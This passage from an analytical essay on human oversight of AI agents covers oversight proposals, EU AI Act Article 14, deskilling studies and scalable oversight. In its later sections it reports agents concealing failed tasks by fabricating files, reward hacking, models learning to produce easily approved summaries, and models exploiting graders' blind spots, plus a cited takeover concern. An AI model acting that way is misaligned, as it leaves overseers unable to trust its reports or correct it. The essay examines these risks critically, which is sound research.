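Passi and Singh ask builders to be selective about what they show. An expert on a high-stakes task might get detailed records, while a novice might get alerts and simple summaries. Builders must then know in advance which cues will matter. But if a builder knows that an agent may substitute one fly for a group, it can often add an automatic check or change the agent to prevent the substitution. So many of the failures left for a human to catch will be ones nobody foresaw, which a display of expected cues is least likely to reveal. A novice who sees only summaries is also the user least likely to suspect that something is missing.

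Users can help builders choose what to show. A company that makes a general coding agent has no reason to know that a fly's legs alternate, but Ryo knows, and the company could give him an easy way to display that plot. This moves some of the work back to users and assumes they know in advance what they will count as correct, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) found that users' criteria were subjective and changed.

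Showing everything is no better, as the Magentic-One log demonstrates. It would be more workable to show selected cues during routine use, keep complete records, and have someone audit a random sample of runs in full. Each new kind of failure found in an audit could become a cue or an automatic check. Passi and Singh want organisations to secure access mainly to records relevant to an incident. They sensibly count a faulty method as an incident, but someone has to notice the fault before anyone can report it. Random audits would look for such faults before there was any sign of trouble.

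### Who answers for an agent's failures

When oversight fails, the nearest person may take the blame for a failure that others did more to cause. Passi and Singh describe this with the term "moral crumple zone", which they borrow from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. The person absorbs responsibility the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An employee is in this position if they must approve an agent's work but have neither the time to inspect it nor the authority to stop it.

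Passi and Singh therefore divide the responsibility between builders, who make agents, and deployers, the organisations that put them to work. Builders should make it easy to trace an output to the steps behind it, and should explain what each control does. Deployers should:

- secure rights to records and independent review before they adopt an agent, and define in advance what counts as an incident;
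- give overseers time, training and staff, and specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or order a rerun;
- arrange review by teams and by the organisation as well as by individual users.

The closest legal counterpart is in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight, which applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It covers much of the same ground:

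| Condition | What Passi and Singh ask for | What Article 14 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Guidance on the agent's controls and their effects | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limitations, and remain aware that people tend to over-rely on its output |
| Observation | Outputs that users can trace, and cues that suit the task | Overseers can monitor the system and interpret its output correctly |
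| Control | Settings that limit the agent before it starts | No specific power to limit tools or data, but measures must suit the system's autonomy |
| Intervention | Named people with authority to halt the agent | Overseers can override or reverse an output, and stop the system "in a safe state" |

Article 14 thus requires much more than a stop button. It differs from the proposal mainly in that it addresses the provider, roughly the builder, who must either build in the oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on providers because over-reliance also depends on a system's design and on where people use it, and making overseers aware of their tendency to over-rely changes neither. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which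 is close to what Passi and Singh ask of employers.

The law fits agents less well in other respects. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, so Article 14 may not apply to them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the models of oversight behind such rules assume there are identifiable moments when a person can step in. Requiring approval for every action would remove the autonomy that makes an agent useful, and a harmful pattern across many actions may become clear only afterwards. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for about a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. The machine lost money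 over the month, although no single sale was an emergency that called for a stop button.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in education, and at 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product-safety law. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. High-risk systems on the market by then will generally be exempt from the rule unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

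## Whether oversight weakens with use, and whether alignment replaces it

Article 14 expects overseers to understand a system and to be able to stop it, but people may lose those abilities by working with the system for a long time. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, make this argument with Passi in a position paper. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

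1. As an agent does more of the work, its user practises that work less and follows it less closely.
2. Constant requests for approval wear down the user's attention.
3. With less skill and attention, the user catches fewer errors.
4. If developers train the agent on the user's approvals, it learns to produce work that is easy to approve, which weakens scrutiny further.

There is some evidence for the first three steps. The fourth is a conjecture.

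### The irony of automation

The argument starts with the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers of factories and aircraft automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, because the plant is behaving strangely, but has had less practice than someone who runs it by hand. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the job manually, and that later generations would lack those skills.

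Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now, which Mitchell and colleagues call situation awareness. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone called in by an alarm does not have that time. Constant watching does not solve the problem, because even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

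Lost awareness is often easier to recover with software agents than with aircraft, because a developer can usually leave an agent's code unused until she has read and understood it. Lost skill takes longer to recover, and she needs it to judge what she reads.

Agents also create a problem by asking for permission so often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests. That figure alone does not prove inattention, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that many were safe. The share of harmful requests that people approve would be better evidence.

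Other data from Anthropic show a mixed pattern rather than a simple decline in oversight. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users also let more actions through automatically, which new users do in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, and an interruption does not prove that the user caught a real mistake.

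Mitchell and colleagues also cite the developers' review shortcuts, such as trusting passing tests, as evidence that the ability to oversee declines. In the original study, Dhanorkar and colleagues call the same shortcuts "necessary adaptations". Passi is an author of both papers. At first, one researcher on the developer study saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as coping mechanisms. They resolved the disagreement by looking again at why developers used the shortcuts. But a shortcut can still be risky when developers have a good reason to take it. In any case, the study cannot show a decline, because the researchers interviewed each developer once and had no earlier measurement for comparison.

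### What studies of lost skill have measured

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which used AI on some days and not others after introducing it. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

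No comparison group went without AI over the same months, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had practised for an average of 27.6 years. They may have been as able to recognise an adenoma as before, but searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI's markings.

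*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A later trial found none. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least five millimetres:

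| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. The trial could have missed a modest decline, because the experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

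Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The harm may therefore be temporary, but this is less reassuring for an overseer, who by definition keeps using the AI, than for a doctor who gives it up. Both studies also tested doctors working without AI, so they did not measure whether a doctor who is using AI notices a growth that the AI has missed, which is the overseer's task.

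Passi and colleagues have studied this question in cancer care. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a year spent with 42 hospital staff as they began using an AI system to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But one planner, who used to draft three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the seven planning specialists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they took longer than they used to.

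The observed change in the number of candidate plans is fairly strong evidence that people explored fewer alternatives. The evidence for lost skill is weaker, since it consists mostly of self-reports, plus an informal exercise. A hospital administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" Ehsan and colleagues answer that the staff would struggle if the system failed. That fear is reasonable, but they did not observe such a failure.

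Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model, and complaints from a developer's blog and an anonymous Reddit post. These sources make it plausible that heavy AI use dulls attention, but they don't measure how well people supervise agents or how that changes over months.

### How careless approval could train an agent

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, rewarding outputs that people rate highly. Mitchell and colleagues fear that tired reviewers could train models badly this way. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs, gets 20 wrong, and can report its work in detail or in a smooth summary. An attentive reviewer who opens the records catches 15 of the errors either way, and so approves 85 jobs. A tired reviewer reads only the report, catching 10 errors and approving 90 jobs if it is detailed, but catching two and approving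 98 if it is a smooth summary. Training on the tired reviewer's approvals would favour smooth summaries, although the work behind them is no better, and later reviewers would then see fewer signs of errors.

This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, whenever developers reward approval and approval stops reflecting good work. Alignment researchers call the general problem reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent that can predict what its overseer will not check could confine its failures to that work. They cite research in which agents concealed failed tasks, for example by fabricating files.

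Evidence supports parts of this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots validated users more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted the more flattering chatbots. But that effect doesn't require users to be tired, and it concerns conversation rather than the approval of an agent's actions. The loop still lacks evidence that developers reward agents for approvals given by tired users at work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies often evaluate agents by completed tasks and user disapproval, but a company can measure something without training on it. The loop would also have to continue across successive versions of a model and depend on approvals from many users, so attentive users could partly offset tired ones.

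Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They propose that a company could look for it by tracking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue.

### Remedies and their costs

They list more than twenty remedies and recommend using several together. One is for reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and leaves a record for later audits. Some of the hospital staff invented a version of this, in which they competed each week to guess the AI's plan before running it. The method suits a single decision such as a treatment plan, but a reviewer cannot form an independent view of every command in a long run, so someone must choose which decisions to review this way.

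A second remedy is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. Airport security similarly projects images of threats into X-rays of baggage. A reviewer who misses an error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Planted errors work even when reviewers do not realise that their attention has slipped.

Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Reviewers who see planted errors could likewise come to think an agent is worse than it is, and reject good work. Telling them right after each test which error was planted should reduce this problem.

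Another difficulty is that a handful of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer misses errors. A reviewer who misses three of ten might miss anywhere from about 7% to 65% over the long run. Testing one person accurately would take many more planted errors and more monitoring. Pooling a whole team's results would give a better estimate with less intrusion, but it would not identify who needs a rest.

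Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers may also change their behaviour to suit the measure. If an employer tracks minutes per review, for example, a reviewer can leave the window open and do something else. In the hospital study, Ehsan and colleagues let clinicians but not management see who had changed a plan and why, and let people hide their names. Employers could apply the same rules to results from planted errors.

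A third remedy is rotation. People could move between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Moving to another task relieves boredom, but the newcomer arrives without a feel for the work in progress, a problem Bainbridge's operators avoided by coming in early. Doing the same task without AI preserves skill, and Bainbridge proposed a short period of it in every shift. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* likewise recommends that employers require practice without AI, as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Such practice reduces output, however. When a physicist at the hospital asked for time to practise by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

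### Letting AI supervise AI

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, offers another response to reviewer fatigue. One branch, scalable oversight, studies how to supervise AI whose work is hard for people to judge, often with help from other AI. Microsoft's 2024 report on appropriate reliance drew on two early scalable oversight experiments.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of texts. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had introduced on purpose. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. The models also seemed able to recognise some flaws they left out of their critiques, so a reviewer could not assume that a short list of flaws was complete.

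In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a way to test oversight before AI outperforms everyone. They used questions that a model answered better than ordinary people did but that experts could still mark. Participants who discussed the questions with the model, knowing that it was unreliable, did better than they had alone and better than the model alone, a standard that participants in the hotel-review experiment had failed to meet.

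Later work applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People working with the critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone, with fewer invented ones.

In all three cases a person still made or checked the judgement. Anthropic has since gone further by letting AI decide most permission requests. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual subscribers and teams. Any rules the user has set apply first, and then a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, decides whether the agent may proceed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode "matched or outperformed human approval" in the company's tests, which included attacks by outside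 specialists.

Anthropic and Passi's co-authors agree that people clicking through prompts make poor supervisors, but they draw different conclusions. Anthropic compared its classifier with what developers approve in practice, so the result shows that AI can beat a tired reviewer, but not that it can beat a rested one with good tools. Most companies may be unwilling to pay for a rested reviewer, however, and for them Anthropic's comparison is the relevant one. The user still has to decide if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. That user has not been following the work and now faces the difficult cases, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

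### Whether alignment makes vigilance unnecessary

Anthropic's claim is about permission requests. Mitchell and colleagues themselves set out the broader objection that people will need to watch AI less as it becomes better aligned. A simple calculation supports this objection. If an agent gets 20 jobs in 100 wrong and an alert reviewer catches 15 of the errors, five get through. If a better agent gets two wrong and a reviewer with no skill left catches neither, only two do. The results improve even though oversight has failed completely. This holds as long as the remaining errors are not much more harmful than the earlier ones and the agent is not hiding them.

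Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated alignment good enough to remove the need for oversight, and that safety rules require oversight now. The first point is sound, but a legal requirement does not show that people will always be needed. Their most durable point is that an agent flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. An agent that sincerely tries to help a biologist can still choose a method her field rejects, because she never said which one she wanted. Better alignment would make the agent more likely to ask her, but she would still need to know the right answer.

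Some people hope that training will correct bad agents because users will give them low ratings. Mitchell and colleagues' last reply is that users often prefer fluent, confident outputs that discourage checking, so no one can rely on their ratings without auditing them against a separate measure of oversight. They add that developers are moving from human feedback to feedback from AI, which leaves human ratings less able to correct agents.

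That addition weakens another part of their case. If AI grades the work, human correction matters less, but so do the careless human approvals that drive the loop they fear. Both worries can apply to a system trained on a mix of human and AI feedback, though neither at full strength. The deeper problem can remain, because an agent can learn to exploit an AI grader's blind spots, just as it can exploit a person's. An AI grader does not get tired, but if developers trained it on human preferences, it may also score confident summaries higher, as people do.

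Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, shares the concern about flawed rewards but fears a much worse outcome, and has warned of a substantial risk that AI systems will take over. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

Mitchell and colleagues mostly fear that people will approve bad work because they are tired or out of practice, so their remedies aim to restore reviewers' attention and skill. Those remedies would only partly address Christiano's problem. A rested expert grades more accurately, so a model has less to exploit, but even an attentive grader can reward work that merely looks good. Planted errors test whether a reviewer notices the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. A model that has learned what its graders check could pass every inspection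 and still be dangerous. To prevent that, developers would have to change how they train and test the model, even if its overseers are alert.
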